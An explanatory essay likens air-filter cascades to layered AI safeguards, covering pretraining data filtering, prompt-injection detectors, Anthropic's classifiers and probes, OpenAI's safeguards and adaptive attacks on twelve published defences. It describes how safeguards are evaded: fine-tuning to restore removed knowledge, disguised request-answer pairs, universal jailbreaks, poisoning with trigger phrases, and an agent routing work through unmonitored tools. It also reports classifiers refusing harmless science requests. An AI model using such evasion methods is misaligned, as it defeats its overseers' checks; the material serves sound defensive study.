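Real buildings are more complicated than the formula. Li, Mayer and colleagues (2025) tested a portable cleaner in a house and found that it could remove 90% of a single burst of particles within two hours when the house was sealed. They then simulated wildfire smoke seeping in continuously, and the cleaner's effectiveness settled at 70%, 45% or 55%, depending on the location in the house.

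Airflow also falls as a filter gets dirty. *Field Evaluation of Do-It-Yourself Air Filtration Solutions for Evaporative Coolers* measured this in 20 homes where residents had fitted filters to coolers that blow in outdoor air. New filters reduced airflow by a median of 13%, and after about three months the reduction was 17%.

### Automatic fan control

Even a perfect filter cleans almost no air when the fan is off. In the Toronto homes, the median ventilation system ran for only 9.6% of the year, so the filters' coverage (the share of the air that passed through them) was low whatever their rating.

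Many portable cleaners now switch on automatically. *Impacts of using auto-mode portable air cleaner on indoor PM2.5 levels* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) describes models that turn on when the concentration of fine particles (PM2.5, those up to 2.5 µm across) rises, and reports that they are widely used in homes. Some manufacturers market this kind of control as "AI". The controller doesn't change the cartridge's rating, but it determines how much air reaches the cartridge.

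Suppose a cleaner in the 50 m³ room has a CADR of 300 m³ an hour at full speed and 60 at low speed. Outdoor air containing 50 micrograms of smoke per cubic metre leaks in and replaces half the room's air every hour. If nothing else removes the smoke, the room settles at about 4 micrograms per cubic metre with the fan at full speed and about 15 at low speed. A controller that speeds up the fan only above 20 micrograms per cubic metre will leave it at low speed indefinitely. The people in the room will breathe nearly four times as much smoke as they would at full speed, even though the filter and controller both work as designed. A sensor that reads too low would have the same effect.

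The drawback of constant full speed is noise, which a literature review by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found was the most frequent complaint about running portable cleaners at high speed in classrooms and hospitals. If people switch off a noisy cleaner, automatic control would have protected them better. *Optimizing air purification for household particulate matters* notes that a cleaner's performance depends on when residents think they should use it and whether they do. Automatic control can therefore work better than manual control but worse than constant running. Smart Air's *Why Auto Mode on Xiaomi, Philips, and Levoit Air Purifiers* calls automatic control a mistake, but Smart Air sells competing purifiers and tested two machines in one Beijing apartment over 13 days.

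A check on an AI system likewise works only on the traffic that goes through it. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the harmful requests it reads, and 5% of all harmful requests arrive through an old interface that it doesn't cover. Then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, of harmful requests get through, and a better classifier would barely reduce that. Here b is the share of harmful traffic that avoids the check, and it can grow if people look for the unguarded route. The model being checked should not control the routing. An agent that can choose between a monitored tool and an unmonitored one decides how much of its own activity is monitored, so developers should fix the route outside the model. Coverage can also include a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's internal traffic.

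## A keyword list in front of a learned classifier: filtering training data

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's input and output checks. One alternative is to filter the training data. *Deep Ignorance* tried this with dual-use biology, knowledge that could help with either medicine or weapons. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford put a keyword list in front of a learned classifier, trained models from scratch on the text that remained, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered text.

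### The two stages and what they cost

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion, used in an "annealing" phase, came from 89 million documents with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions.

Stage one searches each document for 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "polyomavirus". A document with fewer than two of them goes into the training data without further review. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents passed this way, as did 90.6% of those in the final phase.

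Stage two is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise the unwanted biology. It scores a long document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team set the threshold this low because it preferred losing harmless text to keeping harmful text. With a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed 2% of the final-phase documents, compared with 5% at 0.0105.

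Building both stages and running them on all the data took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two-thirds of that went to larger language models that produced labels and examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took only about 0.25%. If those documents were of average length, running it on every document would have taken about 2.9%. The list therefore reduced the classifier's workload by roughly nine-tenths, much as a prefilter in a duct saves filter paper. Still, a developer could probably have spared the computation to run the classifier on every document.

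### A readable list that a language model wrote

The team used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to generate the 6,178 terms rather than choosing them by hand. They gave it 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats and prompted it to extract specialised terms. They prompted it again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their biology collection were in the labelled papers.

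The list is a fixed check that one person could read in a day. How the terms were chosen is harder to audit, because nobody recorded a reason for each one. A published sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which a biosecurity specialist might well have left out. A reader can spot such terms, but would find it much harder to notice missing ones.

### How much the list misses

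Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter flags, or one minus its miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The team tested the list on papers set aside for testing and on versions of them rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. Recall was 98.0% and precision was 58.3%. When the team added web documents that Llama had labelled, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%.

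The second test provides little new evidence about recall, because the list had already flagged the added documents. They could lower its precision but not reveal a miss. The published percentages imply the same number of misses in each test, about 194. The 98% recall was therefore measured on scientific papers, and rewritten versions of them, much like the ones that supplied the terms. It may not hold for forum posts or laboratory manuals.

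The appendix on the filters gives the classifier's threshold but not its precision or recall. The team did not score either stage on the real training data, since labelling enough of it would have been a huge job. They argue instead that the filters must have caught enough, because the resulting models showed so little knowledge of the unwanted biology.

They did read samples of the removed documents and found many false alarms. Both stages flagged a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic. The filter also removed an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

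### Escalating and blocking

In a duct, all the air goes through both filters and either one can stop a particle, so the filters form a blocking series. The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline is an escalation cascade, which Anthropic also uses on live chat traffic. A document that passes the keyword list never reaches the classifier, and the pipeline removes a document only if both stages flag it. The equivalent in a building would be a cheap dust sensor that let air skip the HEPA filter whenever the air seemed clean.

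The two arrangements make opposite errors. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the two stages, and f₁ and f₂ their false alarm rates. If the stages make their errors independently, the combined rates are:

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation cascade | m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂ | f₁f₂ |
| Blocking series | m₁m₂ | f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂ |

Suppose a million items include 1,000 harmful ones. Stage one catches 95% of the harmful items and flags 8% of the harmless ones. Stage two catches 98% and flags 1%.

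| Arrangement | Harmful items missed | Harmless items stopped | Items stage two must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 50 | about 80,000 | none |
| Stage two alone | 20 | about 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalation cascade | 69 | about 800 | about 81,000 |
| Blocking series | 1 | about 89,000 | about 919,000 |

In the series, the miss rates multiply, as penetrations do for HEPA filters in a row. In the cascade, the false alarm rates multiply and the misses from the two stages add up. The cascade misses more than three times as many harmful items as stage two would alone, and even a perfect second stage would leave at least 50 misses. But it stops far fewer harmless items and reduces stage two's work by 92%.

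Overlapping errors also affect the two arrangements differently. If stage one misses everything that stage two misses, the series lets through 20 harmful items instead of 1, but the cascade lets through 50 instead of 69. Overlapping false alarms make the cascade worse: if stage one flags every harmless item that stage two flags, the cascade stops about 10,000 harmless items instead of 800. Some overlap is likely when both stages respond to disease-related words, as the story about oil prices suggests.

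### What the second stage changed

The team compared the cascade with the list alone, which removes every document containing two or more listed terms. Their main two-stage model used the list alone for pretraining, where it removed 8.4% of documents, and added the classifier only in the final phase. The comparison therefore isolates the classifier's effect on the last 50 billion tokens, though not perfectly, because the team filled the gaps in the two-stage data with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to maintain the share of scientific text.

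They measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for choosing at random. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a completion test with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. They measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests.

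| Filter | Removed in final phase | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, with classifier in final phase | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters brought the completion score close to chance. The list alone did better on one biology test and the two-stage filter on the other. With around a thousand questions in each test, differences of one or two points between the filters could be luck. In the final phase, the classifier kept nearly four million documents that the list alone would have removed, without clearly restoring the unwanted knowledge.

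The evidence for a gain in general ability is weaker than it looks, because almost all of the gain comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two-stage model matched the unfiltered one at about 45%, and the list-only model scored 43.2%.

Losing a tenth of the final-phase documents therefore did little harm, and the team concluded that filtering too little was the more common problem. That conclusion depends on how much harm a false alarm does. When a filter removes a harmless document from a training set, other documents contain much of the same information, but a chat service that refused 8% of harmless requests would lose its users.

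A classifier can also produce a partial result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used one to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Their model's score on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while the model kept its useful abilities.

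### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who has the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. *Deep Ignorance* tested this attack on its own models, using 305 million tokens of the papers that the filters were meant to catch. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two processors. Scores on the biology test rose, but both the list-only and the two-stage models still scored below the unfiltered model.

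Circuit breaking, which developers apply after training, did much worse. It scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid it, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

The team does not claim that this barrier is permanent. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, so finding good data is more likely to be the obstacle. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and real weapons information could be harder to assemble.

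Later work tries to make the lost capability harder to recover. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did with filtering alone. *Deep Ignorance* had tested a related method, mixing false biology into the final phase of training, but found no convincing benefit over filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to recover the lost capability in protein models of several sizes.

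A simpler weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. An agent that can search the web could fetch such text itself. A better keyword list would not help, because the information bypasses the filter, like air leaking around it.

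Circuit breaking did help here, because it disrupts the model's use of the information as well as its recall. Filtering and circuit breaking have different weak points, so combining them stopped some attacks that beat either one alone. But none of the defences tested stopped a combined attack in which the team first fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract.

This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests another option, training the removed material back in. It estimates that this would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. It also warns that filters are hard to get right for dual-use information, but considers them safer than current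 methods applied after training.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* tested a smaller model whose developers had removed toxic and harmful text from its training data. The model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour got it to behave badly more often. The paper's explanation is that a model needs precise information to describe a laboratory method, and only a few documents contain it, whereas being rude or willing to help with a crime takes no special knowledge.

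### Text written to get past the filter

Most web text was not written to evade a filter. Whoever wrote an old virology paper had no reason to avoid terms that a language model would later put on a keyword list. The list misses such text by accident, much as filter paper misses some particles, and testing the list on a representative sample can estimate how often this happens.

The exception is data poisoning, in which someone publishes documents in the hope that developers will collect them and a model will learn something harmful from them. A poisoner who knew or guessed the listed terms could misspell them or use other words, and a document with fewer than two listed terms would never reach the classifier. The poisoner might also plant something unrelated to biology that neither stage is designed to detect, such as a phrase that switches off the model's safeguards.

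Attackers have a much easier time with a deployed model, because they can rewrite a prompt and try again within seconds. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a fixed first stage against such prompts. The first stage of its system, GuardChain, uses regular expressions, which are written patterns that software matches against text, to find phrases typical of prompt injection and fragments of computer commands. The second stage is a classifier based on word frequencies, which runs on an ordinary processor. The third is Mamba-130M, a small language model that needs a graphics processor. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on, so GuardChain combines blocking with escalation.

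On 5,924 prompts from the same collections as the training data, the regular expressions settled 17.7% of cases. Adding them to the word-frequency classifier cut the average delay from 49 to 32 milliseconds. It also lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, from 0.968 to 0.909. Some of that drop may have occurred because the chain used a different decision threshold for the classifier.

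The full three-stage chain took 33 milliseconds and scored 0.911, while its last stage, Mamba-130M, took 24 milliseconds and scored 0.960 on its own. The chain did save money, because only 1.9% of prompts needed the graphics processor.

Majhi and colleagues then tested the chain on 3,196 attacks from five collections that the classifiers had not seen in training. The regular expressions caught one, the word-frequency classifier caught another 888, and Mamba-130M caught 397 more, which left 1,910 undetected. Mamba-130M alone caught 97.5% of the attacks, but it also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, while the whole chain flagged 7.

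Most of the missed attacks never reached the last stage. The word-frequency classifier gave little weight to words absent from its training data, so it rated these prompts as harmless with high confidence, and the chain passes on only the uncertain cases. Majhi and colleagues suggest sending more prompts to the graphics processor when unfamiliar attacks are common, which reduces the saving.

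## A cheap learned check in front of an expensive one: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

GuardChain's word-frequency classifier passed most of the unfamiliar attacks as safe, so they never reached the stronger model behind it. Anthropic accepted the same kind of risk when it redesigned the checks meant to stop people from using Claude, its family of language models, to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the new design, a very small learned check screens every conversation, and a larger classifier examines only the few that look suspicious. This takes about 3.5% of the computation that the older design used.

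### Why separate checks on requests and answers fell short

In 2025 Anthropic placed two learned checks, which it called Constitutional Classifiers, around Claude. One checked the user's request and the other checked Claude's answer. Either could stop the conversation, so the pair formed a blocking series, like filters in a duct. The name comes from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from these rules. An auditor can read the whole constitution and still not know how the trained classifiers will treat a particular request.

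According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

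Further testing exposed a weakness in the arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could make the request and the answer each look harmless when read alone. For example, "Two tablets every four hours" may be good or dangerous advice, depending on the drug in the question.

Suppose a request and an answer are harmful only in combination. Separate checks can stop the combination only if one of them flags the request or the answer on its own, which causes false alarms whenever that same text appears in a harmless conversation. A check that reads both can flag only the combination, so it can catch more harm without refusing more legitimate work.

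The disguises also made the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. An answer that gets past the checks may therefore be a poor one, whereas a plutonium particle is no less harmful for having got through a filter. But the two disguises reduced accuracy by very different amounts, which suggests that attackers could find others that reduce it less.

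Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request, then rereads it with the answer so far as each batch of tokens is added. This took no special training. The team gave the whole exchange to the classifier it had built for requests, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. In tests, paid attackers, known as red-teamers, got past it less than half as often per attempt as they got past the separate checks. But it used 50% more compute, because a larger model now read every answer.

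### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger model

To reduce the computation needed, the team put a smaller exchange classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the large one. The smaller model read all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the larger model, and only the larger model could refuse. The team could therefore set the smaller model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections, since a false alarm at that stage used some extra computing time but did not annoy a user.

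The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though a newer and more efficient large model would have cut compute threefold by itself. The small model accounted for about 77% of what remained, even though it was meant to be the less demanding stage. For every 100 exchanges, it used as much compute as 33 readings by the large model, which itself did only 10. The small model is therefore an obvious target for savings, as a prefilter would be if it used three-quarters of a building's filter budget.

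Red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single attack that got detailed answers to all the test questions from this two-stage system. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore cover only one group of attackers working under one set of conditions.

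### A probe that reads the model's own activations

For the final version, the team replaced the small model with something far cheaper. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The model computes them anyway and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

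p = σ(Wᵀψ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token. Training sets the list of weights W and the constant b. The total inside the brackets, called the logit, can be any number. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a logit of 2 to about 88%.

The paper's compute example is a probe that reads 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers, so it has 188,416 weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

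A probe is about the simplest learned check possible, since it fits in one line of algebra. It still can't be audited the way a spending limit can, because although anyone can repeat the sum, reading the 188,416 weights doesn't show which requests the probe will flag.

Training a probe to judge an answer while the model is still writing it takes care, because the training labels cover whole exchanges and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If two exchanges start with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared opening. The team therefore weighted the training error at each token t in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the average logit over the last 16 tokens and τ is a constant, set to 1. Tokens the probe scores as harmless then add almost nothing to the total error, so it can score the opening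 correctly without penalty. A confident false alarm adds a lot, which matches live use, where a single alarm can cut off the rest of an answer. The averaging also keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. With every check set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small model it was meant to replace and almost as well as the large one. Probes that read only some of the layers did worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists are the most likely to notice its errors.

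An earlier Anthropic study had given less reason to expect this. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

### Combining two scores that disagree

In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and passes an exchange on if its score crosses a threshold. An external classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that runs separately from the guarded model, then reads the exchange as text. The system combines the two logits:

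z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe's logit is 2 (an 88% probability that the exchange is harmful) and the classifier's is −1 (27%), the combined logit is 0.65, or about 66%. If the classifier's logit is −3 (5%) instead, the combined logit drops to −0.25, or 44%. The probe's score still carries slightly more than half the weight in the final decision, whereas the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had no further effect once it had passed a document to the classifier.

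Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow" deployment, which records what the check would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the external classifier and 500 would be flagged for refusal, so the combined score clears more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalates.

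Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the external classifier tend to give high scores to different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which shows how closely two checks agree when each orders the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between that classifier and the smaller external one.

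The probe and the external classifiers learned from the same kind of examples, so the training data cannot explain the difference. However, both external classifiers are language models that read the text, while the probe reads the guarded model's internal response to it. Littlewood and Miller described this case for software, where different methods fail together less often than one method used twice.

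Agreement between scores is only indirect evidence about joint failures, though, because two checks could rank thousands of attempts quite differently and still both underrate the same ten dangerous ones. A better test is to count the attacks that get past the combination. On the same collection of exchanges, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while pairing the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. The team chose each pair's weights using the test data, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe's pair.

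All these exchanges came from people attacking other versions of the system. Someone attacking the combination would look for inputs that lower both scores, and could find some. Anthropic argues that this will be difficult because an attacker has much less control over a model's internal activations than over its text. That is plausible, but the correlation measured on old attacks doesn't show it.

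### How the four systems compared

Red-teamers in each campaign had to find one strategy to get useful answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six, each with a detail score at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. Maximum payments ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

| System | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk findings | Red-team queries | Findings per 1,000 queries |
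|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The staged design saves a lot of computation, and the saving is easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

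The new design accounts for a drop in refusals of about a third, from 0.073% in the version of the older design that the team rebuilt for this comparison to 0.05%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it measures from the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38%. The final system also refuses more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. Their one high-risk finding took 30 hours, and nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. The result is encouraging, but one finding is too few to show that the final system is harder to break than the two-stage cascade. If the two were equally hard to break, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, with about an even chance of one or none. At the separate classifiers' rate, the average would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of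 one or none.

These calculations treat every query as an independent trial, which can overstate the strength of the evidence because a red-teamer may send hundreds of variations on one idea. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is better. The three systems that use them had a total of 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers.

The campaigns also differed in ways that affect the comparison. The four systems guarded three different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the two-stage cascade, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, changed how it paid participants, and began giving them sample questions with the scoring criteria.

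A finding rate per thousand queries, unlike penetration, measures how many queries attackers made for each success, and they can reuse a method once it has worked.

### Misses that no later stage can catch

In a room air cleaner, every particle that gets through the prefilter reaches the HEPA filter, whereas the probe in Anthropic's system clears about 94.5% of traffic without sending it to the external classifier. As in any escalation cascade, later stages can't catch harmful traffic that the first stage clears, so the probe's threshold is the most important setting in the system.

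The threshold for escalation is at least set low. The probe missed 1.4% of attacks when the team set it to flag one ordinary conversation in a thousand. In live use it flags about one in eighteen, so it should miss fewer of the same attacks. The probe also scores the exchange throughout the answer, so a request that looks innocent at first can still trigger an escalation later.

The probe is unusually strong for a first stage that takes little compute. Coarse prefilters and GuardChain's regular expressions are far weaker than the stages behind them, but the probe was almost as good as the external classifier. A developer can more safely let a first check clear traffic when it is nearly as accurate as the check behind it. On this evidence, the probe meets that condition for the attacks Anthropic has collected.

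The probe's rating does not carry over to other models, however. A HEPA cartridge tested in a laboratory can be used in any building with a suitable housing, but a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so the developer has to train and test a new probe for each release.

Anthropic's system can also leak around its filters, as an air cleaner can. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

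### OpenAI's topic check and safety reasoner

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, but its first stage only has to recognise a conversation's subject, whereas Anthropic's probe tries to recognise harm from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether each conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Messages on those subjects go to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to assign the response to a threat category and block it if it is too dangerous.

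Recognising a subject is generally easier than recognising a bad intention in someone who writes about it. However, a topic check also sends harmless messages, such as biology students' homework, to the safety reasoner. An attacker can still get past the check by hiding the subject, so OpenAI uses several topic classifiers at once. Some read the model's activations, and another is an updated version of an older classifier. Any one of them can send a message to the safety reasoner, so a harmful message gets past the check only if they all miss it. This restores some of the advantage of filters in series, as long as the classifiers do not all miss the same messages.

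For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with two GPT-5.6 models earlier in 2026.

OpenAI also trains the model to refuse dangerous biological requests, and it keeps this training separate from that of its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The reasoning is sound, but separate training may not make the safeguards fail independently, just as separate development did not make independently written programs do so. Anthropic at least measured a rank correlation, while OpenAI's system card gives no figure for how often the model and the classifiers fail on the same request.

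Independent tests show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, judged it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and then tried to block them. It expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind.

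SecureBio's false alarm rate of 4.7% and Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% are not comparable, because SecureBio asked only about biology, while most of Anthropic's live traffic has nothing to do with weapons or laboratories. If one conversation in a hundred were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals occurred in those conversations, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology and chemistry conversations were refused.

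### The newest models

Complaints about false alarms continued through 2026, and both companies made false alarms less disruptive for users. When GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked a request, OpenAI let the user retry it on a less capable model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 automatically switches to a less capable model after some biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85%, mostly benefiting people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. A reduction that large suggests that many of the earlier alarms were false.

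*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, and that a new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about.

Anthropic now also bases access on who the user is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research or defensive security work can apply for Mythos. Checking an organisation's identity can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one, which a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot do reliably.

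OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI had also adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak.

Before the release, SecureBio tested the model with the biological classifiers on and off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of requests for help in evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused these requests, although earlier models had. With the full safeguards on, every version refused. A tester who examined only the complete system would have missed that one of its layers had almost stopped working on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request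 with the classifiers off.

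## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Anthropic and OpenAI both had outsiders invent new attacks on their safeguards. The designers of many published defences use an easier test, trying a fixed list of known attacks and reporting how many succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the twelve.

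The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, argue that a defence should face an adaptive attacker, who studies that defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker also knows how the defence is built. Researchers in image recognition learned to test this way after variants of simple, known attacks had repeatedly broken defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language model defences are tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago.

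### What happened to the twelve defences

Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injections hidden in the emails or web pages that an AI system reads. The table gives the share of test cases in which adaptive attackers succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in a prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
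| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains agents to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
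| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test to spot tampering | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if attackers knew the design |

Standard fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two defences at the top of the table and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* found useful alongside filtered training data, failed completely in the retest.

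The four detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard) are the defences most like a filter in a duct, because a developer can put one before or after a model without changing it. Three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. Many of the texts that got past them did not look harmful out of context, so a detector could not have blocked them without also blocking many more harmless texts.

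Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every case the team evaluated. They produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors, including 123 under the strictest setting. The team compared methods on a selection of scenarios, where the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, the team's automated search in 69%, and the fixed attacks in none. Counting the participants' successes collectively favours them, since one success among hundreds of people is enough, but real attackers can also share what works.

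These results don't show how often the defences would fail in ordinary use. The team wanted to know whether attackers could break each defence at all, not how much effort it would take. It allowed itself plenty of computing power, and its attacks on the detectors relied on feedback that a commercial service could withhold. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each original paper's test.

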